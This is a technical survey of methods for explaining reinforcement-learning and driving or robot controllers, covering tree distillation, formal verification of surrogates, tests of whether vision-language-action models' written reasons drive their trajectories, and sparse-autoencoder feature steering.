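Basic DAgger counts all wrong commands equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how misleading this can be with an example that amounts to a corridor. Stepping down at one square near the left end leads to a large prize, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The controller walks left from almost everywhere and steps down at the correct square. An imitation that always goes left agrees with the controller in every square but one, yet it walks past the prize and earns nothing, while an imitation that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the controller.

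Their method, VIPER, therefore uses the controller's Q-function to measure what a mistake costs. The loss of a tree π in state s is

loss(s) = V(s) - Q(s, π(s)).

V(s) is the Q-value of the controller's own action, so the loss is the drop in expected reward from taking the tree's action instead. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of this loss over the states the tree reaches equals the expected difference in total reward between the controller and the tree. For the lane vehicle, with costs instead of rewards, the loss is 4(u + 0.5x)². The matrix M gave the same penalty for departing from the best command.

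Standard tree-fitting software does not minimise this loss, so VIPER changes the data by drawing records at random, with a probability proportional to V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in that state. This difference is the loss from taking the worst action. Suppose the lane vehicle can command only -0.5, 0 or +0.5. At an offset of 1 m, the total costs of these commands are 2, 3 and 6, so the weight is 6 - 2 = 4. At 0.1 m they are 0.83, 0.03 and 1.23, so the weight is 1.23 - 0.03 = 1.2. VIPER would draw the first state more than three times as often, making the fitted tree more likely to choose the right action there.

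If the controller has no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the controller gives to each action. VIPER can therefore be used with PPO, though taking an action with a low probability would not necessarily reduce the return much.

In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves) for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

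### A tree that always steers the right way

A tree gives the same command everywhere within a leaf, which can be a problem even if every test is sensible. The two-leaf tree that commands -0.5 at positive offsets and +0.5 at negative ones always steers in the same direction as the original controller, and at 1 m it gives exactly the same command. But from 0.25 m, the tree makes the vehicle oscillate forever between 0.25 m and -0.25 m, at a cost of 0.5625 per step. The original controller settles from the same position at a total cost of 0.125.

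More leaves can make the swings smaller. A third leaf that commands zero within 0.25 m of the centre line stops them, but the vehicle may then stay up to 0.25 m off-centre. No tree with a finite number of constant commands can bring this vehicle to the centre line from every starting offset, because the commands would have to shrink with the offset.

A leaf can also hold a formula. A tree with the single leaf u = -0.5x is the original controller. Bastani and colleagues first used a tree with constant leaves to balance a pole on a cart. Both the tree and the network it imitated kept the pole up in every test, but neither reliably brought the system to rest. The researchers then fitted a three-node tree with linear leaves to a controller based on the linear quadratic regulator. Using a close approximation of the dynamics, they proved that this tree is stable near the upright position.

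*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project, shows the same effect on an inverted pendulum. The students added noise to a neural controller's commands while recording, so that the log would include recoveries from near-falls, and then fitted a tree at most seven tests deep. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. However, the force switched direction rapidly, which could wear out real hardware, and the pole swung between two angles instead of settling. The reported angles conflict, since the pole supposedly swings to about 0.5 radians on either side but an episode ends at 0.209. The rapid switching is still believable, because each leaf of the tree outputs a constant force, which would be expected to cause it.

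### Performing as well, acting alike and having the same reasons

Three claims about a surrogate are easy to confuse: that it performs as well as the controller, that it gives the same commands, and that it shows the controller's reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report evidence on all three in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They used PPO to train a neural controller for a simulated power grid with 14 substations. The controller relieves overloaded lines by changing connections inside the substations. They distilled it into two surrogates, a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest that combines the outputs of 100 larger trees.

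The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that one reason for the difference is that the network chooses actions randomly and sometimes draws a worse one when several have similar probabilities, while the tree always gives the same action in the same situation. Running the network with its most likely action at every step could test this. In one episode, the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit.

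The tree chose the network's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, and the forest did so in 63.3%. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 points of the tree's agreement with the network. A rule that always chose this one action would then match the network in at least about 68% of test states, which is more often than the forest and at most about 10 points below the full tree.

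The tree and the network seem to make their decisions for different reasons. When Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the inputs to see which ones mattered, line loadings were most important for the network and existing connections for the tree. An explanation that is true of the tree, such as "it switched because this element was on that busbar", could therefore be false of the network. The evidence is not conclusive, because such rankings are unreliable when inputs are correlated.

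Even an imitation that matches every logged command can give the wrong reasons for them. The lane vehicle's two sensors always agree, so a tree that splits on the sensor the controller does not use fits the log as well as one that splits on the sensor it does use. The first tree could match the controller until a sensor failed. In the Pong experiment, the tree could not have reproduced the network's reasoning step by step, because the network received images and the tree received positions and velocities.

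Close agreement does not guarantee good performance either. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) imitated a Q-learning network for Lunar Lander. A tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of its reward. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. In two other games, one of their controllers always chose the same action, so any surrogate could match it without revealing anything.

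### What a proof about a tree covers

Trees are also easier to verify mathematically than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues fitted a 31-node tree to a network that played a simplified Pong. The tree scored perfectly in testing, but a formal check revealed a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this failure. The researchers added one condition to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

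*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees for a team of five simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets on a grid. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of states when they used 50 input features designed by the researchers, such as the distance to the nearest target, but in only 78.2% with the raw inputs. Farooq and Iqbal then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a formal model. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

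This result does not apply directly to the networks, because in the worst case every disagreement between tree and network could lead to a collision. With 200 steps per episode and disagreement in 2.1% of states, the upper bound on the collision probability is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound stays below 1% only if tree and network disagree no more than once in about 29,000 steps.

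Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. The safety results they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' results, while the probability of capturing all targets differed by 4.4 points. These simulations provide useful evidence about the networks, but they did not require the trees.

Even for the trees, the probabilities are estimates, because the model checker analyses the drones in pairs and approximates the behavior of the others from recorded runs. Farooq and Iqbal put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the limit of 1%, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below it.

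A stronger guarantee is possible with an exact model that has finitely many states. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a small tree whose value is within a chosen ε of the best possible. For a task such as reaching a goal, the value is the probability of success. The tool starts from a controller calculated by a model checker, not from a neural network. It leaves out states the controller never reaches and choices that make little or no difference, then checks the finished tree against the model.

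In one example, a robot crosses a hillside divided into squares and has a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. A tree that reproduces the optimal controller exactly has 33 nodes. With ε = 0.001, a tree with five nodes is enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the end, then down.

The guarantee covers only the total result from the given starting state in the given model. If the lane vehicle starts 1 m to the right of the centre line, the best controller never takes it to the left. A tree with this guarantee could therefore steer the wrong way everywhere on the left, and a gust that the model omits might push the vehicle there. The choice of ε also matters more when failures are rare. If the best controller fails in 0.1% of runs, an ε of 0.01 allows a tree that fails in 1.1%, or 11 times as often.

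The guarantee also does not require the tree to choose the same actions as the original controller, or to choose them for the same reasons. With ε = 0.01, Kinská and colleagues obtained trees with a single node on 18 of 38 benchmarks. In one of these benchmarks, several processes compete for a shared resource. The tool's predecessor needed 171,373 nodes to record every choice, but one node is enough because every choice is certain to lead to success. This is useful to know about the task, but it does not explain why the original controller made any particular choice.

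### Deploying the tree

If the tree itself drives the vehicle, nobody needs to ask whether it is faithful to the controller, because it is the controller. The tests on the way to a leaf are the actual reason for the command. The disadvantage is that the tree may control the system less well. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Higher rewards are better:

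| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar, climbing a hill | -101 | -102 |
| Lunar Lander, discrete commands | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the first three tasks, replacing the network with a tree reduces the reward only slightly or even increases it. On the two robots, the tree loses roughly half the reward. A larger tree can come closer to the network's reward. Bastani and colleagues fitted one with 9,757 nodes to a weaker network for HalfCheetah, and it kept 96% of the reward, but a tree of that size is hardly readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep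 tree themselves.

Ringer and Tokic prune large trees to make them readable. One of their methods removes the least-used branches, runs the tree again and restores the branches if the reward has fallen too far. The rerun is important because a rarely used branch may handle an emergency. On Lunar Lander with continuous commands, a pruned tree with 32 leaves earned an average reward of 206, compared with 236 for the full tree and 262 for the network. Results varied widely between episodes, and some pruned trees with about 120 leaves earned less than 140.

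For a simple task, it makes sense to deploy a small tree if it performs well in closed loop, including on measures the reward may omit, such as chattering. For a walking robot, an engineer would probably keep the network and use a tree only as an approximate description of it. A deployed tree can still be unsafe. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend running their grid tree only with separate limits on its actions and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar states.

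### Surrogates built from Shapley values

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes SILVER, a method that uses Shapley values to choose the states on which to fit a surrogate. For each recorded state, SILVER calculates the Shapley value of every input and treats these values as the coordinates of a point. It groups the points into one cluster per action, finds points equally far from two cluster centres, and converts them back into states. These states should lie where the controller switches from one action to another, and SILVER fits a linear regression to them.

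SILVER infers the actions from the distances between clusters, which works only if similar credits mean the same action. The original version was limited to two actions. With more, a point may lie close to several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the controller would choose. Qian and Zhao solve this by querying the controller in each of these states. In the game MsPacman, which has nine actions, this gave them 36 states, one for each pair of actions, which is very little data for a model with 16 inputs.

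ReShap, which came later, fits trees and regressions to all the recorded states and actions instead of selecting states, and uses Shapley values only to annotate the result. The surrogates therefore learn only from recorded runs, whereas DAgger would also query the controller in states the surrogates reach themselves.

ReShap also shows that the form of the surrogate matters. Its linear regression predicts the number of the action and rounds it, although action 7 need not be in any sense between actions 6 and 8. In RoadRunner, a game with 18 actions, this regression got almost no reward. The trees did much better, but their tests can be hard to interpret. The first test in one MsPacman tree is whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but this feature is an image-processing network's output and has no established meaning. In Lunar Lander, the rules are easier to understand because the inputs are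 quantities such as speed and angle.

### Turning rules into text and text into rules

Many users would rather read a sentence than a decision tree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a tree with DAgger, extract the path for one decision and give it to a language model to explain. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, for example, an engineer robot moves east and the path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, so the language model can write that the robot is exploring rather than clearing rubble.

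The researchers caution that the tree does not model causes and that its rules only help to infer possible intent. The text can also include claims that the path does not support. For robots exploring with a long-term goal, the text gave the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases but the right goal in only 5.

Researchers can also test a textual explanation by turning it back into rules. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) generate sentences that state when a controller takes an action, such as when interference is low and signal strength is high. They convert the sentences into rules, compare the rules' actions with the controller's, and then let the rules run the system. On CartPole, the rules matched the controller in about 73% of states, compared with about half for random guessing between the two possible actions.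 When the rules ran the system, they achieved only 17.4% of the best score.

Terra and colleagues also applied the method to a controller that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas. Rules with six levels per input, from very low to very high, matched the controller in 80.2% of recorded states and earned a reward of 10.10. Rules with only two levels matched it in 70.4% but earned 10.88, close to the controller's 11.08. The six-level rules therefore describe the controller better, but an operator who wants to replace it might choose the two-level rules.

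## Explaining large driving and robot models from their written reasons and internal activity

Some driving models write an explanation before they act. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. It produces text about the scene, for example that it will nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of its lane, and then outputs a trajectory, usually a list of positions for the next few seconds. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the link between the text and the trajectory is often weak, so reading the text may not be enough to explain the car's behavior.

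### From images to text to a trajectory

Let o stand for everything the model observes, z for the text and a for the trajectory. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a model as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o).

The model generates the text from its observations, then generates the trajectory from both the text and the observations. Models connect the text to the trajectory in different ways. AutoVLA uses one network, which writes the text and then continues with tokens that represent short movements. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a single sentence, and a second network, the action expert, uses the language model's internal activity to refine random noise into a trajectory. ORION's planner receives a vector from the language model rather than the text.

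The model usually learns first by imitating recorded drives and the reasons that accompany them. Some models are then trained with reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers for one scene, a reward function scores them, and the training software makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not learn a Q-function, so engineers have none to inspect.

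Large driving models differ in their rewards and in which parts reinforcement learning adjusts. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe the reward for Alpamayo-1.5 as a mixture of trajectory quality, reasoning quality and agreement between the two. OpenREAD receives separate rewards for accurate trajectories and for correct answers to questions about driving. In RecogDrive, reinforcement learning adjusts only the trajectory planner and leaves the language model unchanged.

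The term π(a | z, o) contains o as well as z, so the trajectory can follow the images directly and ignore the text. Suppose the lane vehicle writes down its offset as z before it steers, and then commands

u = -0.5[(1 - w)x + wz].

As long as the written offset is correct, z = x and the command is -0.5x for every w. The vehicle ignores its own text when w = 0 and steers by the text alone when w = 1, but an engineer cannot use logs of normal driving to distinguish the two. If the engineer changes the text from 1 m to -1 m while the vehicle is really at 1 m, the command changes from -0.5 to -0.5 + w, so the change equals w.

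In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, but functional reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. Learning to write reasons could improve a model's driving by teaching it to notice more, even if the finished model never uses the text.

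### Editing the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, October 2026). They let each model write its reasons, edited the text, fed it back and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. Some edits changed the meaning by rewriting the decision with a language model, negating it with a template or substituting a decision from another scene. Other edits removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with dots.

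A network can react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect on the trajectory from the effect of each edit. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows the average displacement over the whole trajectory, in metres, on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

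| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | -0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
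| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Missing text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than text with the wrong meaning does. Changing the meaning of ORION's written decision moves the trajectory no further than a paraphrase does. Missing text may disrupt these models simply because their training included few or no examples of it.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Edits that change the meaning of the text move its trajectory by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the text moves it barely more than paraphrasing does. The text therefore seems to add little to what the model already gets from its cameras, but a contradictory sentence can still change the trajectory.

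Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. The percentages alone don't quite establish this, because a model that fully obeyed an edit wouldn't necessarily move its trajectory as far as blanking the cameras does. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" might require a shift of only a metre or so, and a model could make that shift in full and still score far below 100%. The displacement also doesn't show whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text specified. The near-zero results for AutoVLA and ORION are easier to interpret, since a reversed decision should move the trajectory by more than a few centimetres.

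The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning. A negated decision has six times as large an effect in Alpamayo-1.5 as in Alpamayo-R1, and a decision from another scene has nearly seven times as large an effect. The effect of a rewritten decision is only a third larger. A reward for agreement between text and trajectory could produce these differences, but this is only one pair of models, and the reward also had other parts.

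### Removing objects and checking directions

The text should also depend on what is in front of the car. Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the reasons from the camera images, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran three of the models again. They prepared edited images for 425 objects. The new text did not treat the erased object as present in any of the evaluated cases. This is encouraging, but a program that only captions images would pass the same test.

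The new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text about nudging right because of the stopped truck. After the edit, it generated text about nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

In scenes where the original text named a side, AutoVLA's original trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The same was true in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning made the trajectory more sensitive to edited text, but it did not make the unedited text describe the trajectory more accurately.

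AutoVLA's text thus predicts its direction well, although changing the meaning of that text has little effect. The driving instruction AutoVLA receives could explain this, since it can shape both the text and the trajectory. The Alpamayo result may understate how well the models' text matches their trajectories, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started.

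### Questions about causes

CausalDriveBench, from September 2026, tests whether models understand what makes a car behave as it does. For example, a car might drive through a green light with a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light affects what the car does now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to label these roles in real scenes. From the labels, they built 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered versions of the scenes.

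They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%. Four driving models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Formatting may explain part of the shortfall, because answers that the software could not parse counted as wrong.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although Chembu and colleagues list Cosmos-Reason as its language model. OpenREAD scored only 2.3 percentage points below the general-purpose model it builds on. From these results on three models, Chembu and colleagues hypothesize that rewarding agreement between text and trajectory ties the text to ordinary driving and makes the model worse at answering unusual questions. They did not retrain any of the models with a different reward.

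Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the error of the planned trajectory was -0.1. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. A comparison between models also can't show whether any one model uses its reasoning to plan.

The altered scenes provide more direct evidence. Each model received a changed premise, such as a red light instead of a green one, while the cameras still showed the original scene. ORION kept essentially the same trajectory in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive in 89.0%. The best model, WiseAD, changed its trajectory appropriately in 48.7% of cases.

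In a masking test, Chembu and colleagues used one scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the reasoning of four models with five texts, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. When the models had the camera images, none of the texts visibly changed any model's trajectory. OpenREAD began to respond to the texts when the researchers hid the images, and responded clearly when they also hid the car's past motion. Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond even then. Removing its reasoning also made no difference as long as it had the images and past motion.

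The studies agree that images matter far more than text, that ORION barely responds to changed text, and that Alpamayo-1.5 can work without its reasoning. They disagree about whether contradictory text affects Alpamayo-1.5. Manalu and colleagues found an average shift of about half a metre, while the masking test found none. Manalu and colleagues' study is better evidence because it covers 349 scenes and controls for wording. An average shift can also come from a minority of scenes, so a test on one scene, like the masking test, could easily miss it. The masking test is therefore too narrow to show that this model never uses its text.

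If a car's text mentions a pedestrian who isn't there and its cameras show a clear road, the car may drive better by relying on the cameras and ignoring the text. But the text is then a poor explanation of the car's driving.

### Consistent text and text that causes the action

In a July 2026 paper, Foutter and colleagues distinguish mechanistic from behavioral faithfulness. A model is mechanistically faithful if its text is a causal step on the way to the action. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, and the images must not be able to bypass the text and restore the original action. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the observations, the text and the action be consistent, which an observer can check without changing anything.

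In the lane example, only w = 1 is mechanistically faithful, but every w passes the behavioral check as long as the written offset is correct. The mechanistic standard is also very strict, because a short sentence can't contain the exact positions of 20 waypoints, and a car that planned from the sentence alone would probably drive badly. In practice, the size of w is more informative than whether it equals 1.

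Foutter and colleagues first had an annotator compare the text generated by two Alpamayo checkpoints, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples. The later checkpoint often had the better trajectory even when its text was unchanged or worse. Better driving after reinforcement learning therefore does not imply better explanations.

Their remedy is a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller vision-language model that checks five links:

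- the images and the scene description,
- the description and the justification,
- the justification and the chosen manoeuvre,
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory,
- the justification and the trajectory.

Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The researchers then trained a driving model by reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate trajectories and for passing Pinocchio's checks. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany after training on scenes from the United States:

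| Training | Trajectory error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio and trajectory accuracy | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The critic makes the text considerably more consistent but slightly reduces accuracy. But Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and evaluated the final results, so part of the gain may be a closer fit to Gemini's judgments.

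The researchers also used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. A model can learn to write text that matches a trajectory it would have chosen anyway. Applying Manalu and colleagues' text edits to the retrained model would show whether the text had also gained influence over the trajectory.

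### Splitting internal activity into features

If the text is unreliable, an engineer can look at the activity inside the network instead. Each layer produces a list of numbers, but a single number rarely has one meaning, because the network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the layer's activity h as a sum of learned directions,

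h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... ,

where b is a constant and most of the strengths f are zero at any moment. Each direction d is a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error and either penalises the total strength or keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose a layer uses two numbers to represent three features: offset along (1, 0), speed along (0, 1) and a nearby obstacle along (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) could mean an offset of 1.2 and a speed of 1.6, or an obstacle at strength 2. A penalty on total strength favors the obstacle, because its total is 2 and the total for offset and speed is 2.8. The obstacle is a sensible guess if few features are active at once, but it can be wrong.

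To name a feature, people or software look at the situations in which it is active. A name obtained in this way shows only a correlation, as a bright area on a saliency map does. Steering tests whether the feature also affects the action. An engineer multiplies its strength by a factor α while the model runs, so the activity changes to

h + (α - 1)f d.

Setting α = 0 removes the feature, and α > 1 amplifies it. If a feature named "obstacle" contributes to braking, amplifying it should make the car brake harder.

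### Features in a driving planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a planner they had trained to imitate recorded drives. The planner uses one front camera, the car's past motion and the intended route (left, right or straight) to propose 50 trajectories, then selects the one with the lowest predicted error. It uses no language model or reinforcement learning.

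The researchers grouped features that tend to be active together and found four clusters, one for left turns, one for right turns and two for driving straight at low and high speed. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive because the route was one of the planner's inputs and entered the part of the network that they analysed. The accuracies for the three routes also imply that about 78% to 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would be right that often.

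Other tests show that the features also depend on the image. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the route and past motion explained another 18.5%. When the researchers edited a green light to red, a few features changed strongly and the planned trajectory switched from driving on to stopping.

Steering the model by amplifying individual features gave weaker results. Among the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, amplification changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response explained about 3% of the variance in the effect. Many features that respond to a stop sign thus contribute little to braking for it.

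The features also helped a small add-on network choose better trajectories, reducing the error by 3.44%. The same add-on achieved 80% of that improvement when given the raw activity instead, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the sparse features. All these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner's trajectories never moved the car or changed the next image, so they can't show whether steering a feature would make a car stop safely at a junction.

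### Steering robot arms

Studies of robot arms have tested features in closed loop. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined OpenVLA and π0.5, two models that learned to control robots from demonstrations. They used the path of the robot's hand to identify key moments, such as when it approached or released an object, and looked for features whose activity changed at those moments. They then removed these features one at a time.

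OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0% of simulated tasks. Removing a feature linked to key moments reduced its success rate to 48.8% on average, while removing a randomly chosen feature left it at 68.7%. Removing features that were simply very active reduced it to about 64%, so the strength of a feature's activity doesn't explain the larger drop.

In the part of π0.5 that produces the actions, removing almost any highly ranked feature reduced success to near zero, while removing random features usually had a much smaller effect. The researchers interpret this as broad sensitivity. The result shows that the robot needs these features but reveals little about what they mean.

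Jin and colleagues also tested the autoencoder itself by replacing OpenVLA's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without steering. Success fell to 34.8% at the last layer and almost to zero at three earlier layers. The reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variance, so the small remainder contained something essential to performance. For steering, the researchers therefore kept the original activity and added only the change caused by the chosen feature.

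Amplifying a feature can also change how a robot performs a task without making it fail. In each of two bowl-placing tasks, multiplying one feature of π0.5 by 1.5 made the arm lift the bowl higher, by an average of 6.1 cm in one task and 7.2 cm in the other, and every trial succeeded. One of the two features came from the random sample, so the ranking had missed a feature with a clear effect. On a physical robot, steering changed how close the arm came to the requested object, but not reliably enough to control which object it approached.

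Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use a stricter naming rule. They give a feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name is true almost every time the feature is active and still holds in new runs. They then held individual features of OpenVLA at a high value. For 12 of 14 motions, the share of steps in which the arm moved as named rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Equally large changes to random features did not have this effect. This is much stronger evidence for a name than its match with recorded activity.

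### Explaining a robot's failures

Ahmed and colleagues also use the named features to explain failures. Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. An observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, their method attributes the failure to an early decision to close.

The named features detected failures in π0.5 about as well as the full activity did. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random failure above a random success, was 0.991 for the features and 0.988 for the full activity. The features also produced half as many false alarms. But detecting failures well doesn't prove that the accompanying explanation is correct. To test the report about the gripper, one could suppress the closing feature in the same situation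 and see whether the arm continues to the bowl.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, test whether a failure warning comes early enough to help. They restarted OpenVLA from saved moments of failed runs to estimate when recovery had become nearly impossible. Before that point, failure prediction had an area under the curve of 0.71 with sparse features and 0.65 with raw activity, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. A sensitive alarm gave a timely warning for 88% of failures but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% and timely warnings to 33%.

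Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when certain features became active. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average at identifying matching clips, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One description sounded as specific as the others but did much worse than its shuffled counterpart. The researchers did not steer the features, so the descriptions show what tends to accompany a failure and only suggest possible causes.

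### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The evidence on sparse features comes mainly from models trained by imitation, since the driving planner, OpenVLA and π0.5 all learned from recorded behavior. The methods don't depend on how a network learned. An autoencoder needs records of the network's activity, and steering requires access to that activity while the network runs. Both would work on a large controller trained by reinforcement learning, but an engineer would have to find and test its features from scratch. These methods may add little for the small drone controller with 15 inputs, because its inputs already have names and an engineer can vary them directly.

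Tests of written reasons apply only to models that write them. Among these, Alpamayo-1.5, OpenREAD and the model trained with Pinocchio went through reinforcement learning that could change both the text and the trajectory. Results may not transfer even between versions of the same model. Negating the written decision had little effect on Alpamayo-R1, but the effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was six times as large. Engineers therefore need to repeat the edits after every round of training.

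## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

To test a driving model's written reasons, researchers edited the text and watched the trajectory. To test whether a Q-function suits the road, an engineer can compare M_uu with a fitted model. In both cases, someone works out what should happen if the explanation is true and then checks whether it does. The same procedure works for any explanation that makes a claim about the controller:

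1. Turn the explanation into a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Write down the range of states it should cover before looking at any results.
3. Compare the prediction with what the controller does in fresh states, which played no part in producing the explanation. Include rare states and states close to failure.
4. If the explanation can choose actions itself, let it run the system and compare its run with the controller's.
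5. Change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and watch what the controller does.
6. Repeat the whole test with new data and new random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices.

The table gives a prediction for each of several kinds of explanation. All but the last concern the lane vehicle.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The controller follows u = -0.5x | At an offset of 0.8 m, it commands -0.4 |
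| Sensor 2 has no influence | Freezing sensor 2 leaves every command unchanged |
| The controller expects a total cost of 2 from 1 m | Runs from 1 m cost 2 on average |
| Effort weighs twice as much as offset | Retraining on the wet road changes the gain to 0.59 |
| A full correction would have reached the centre line | A run that starts with this correction is at 0 m after one step |
| The car nudges right because of a stopped truck | Without the truck, it does not nudge right |

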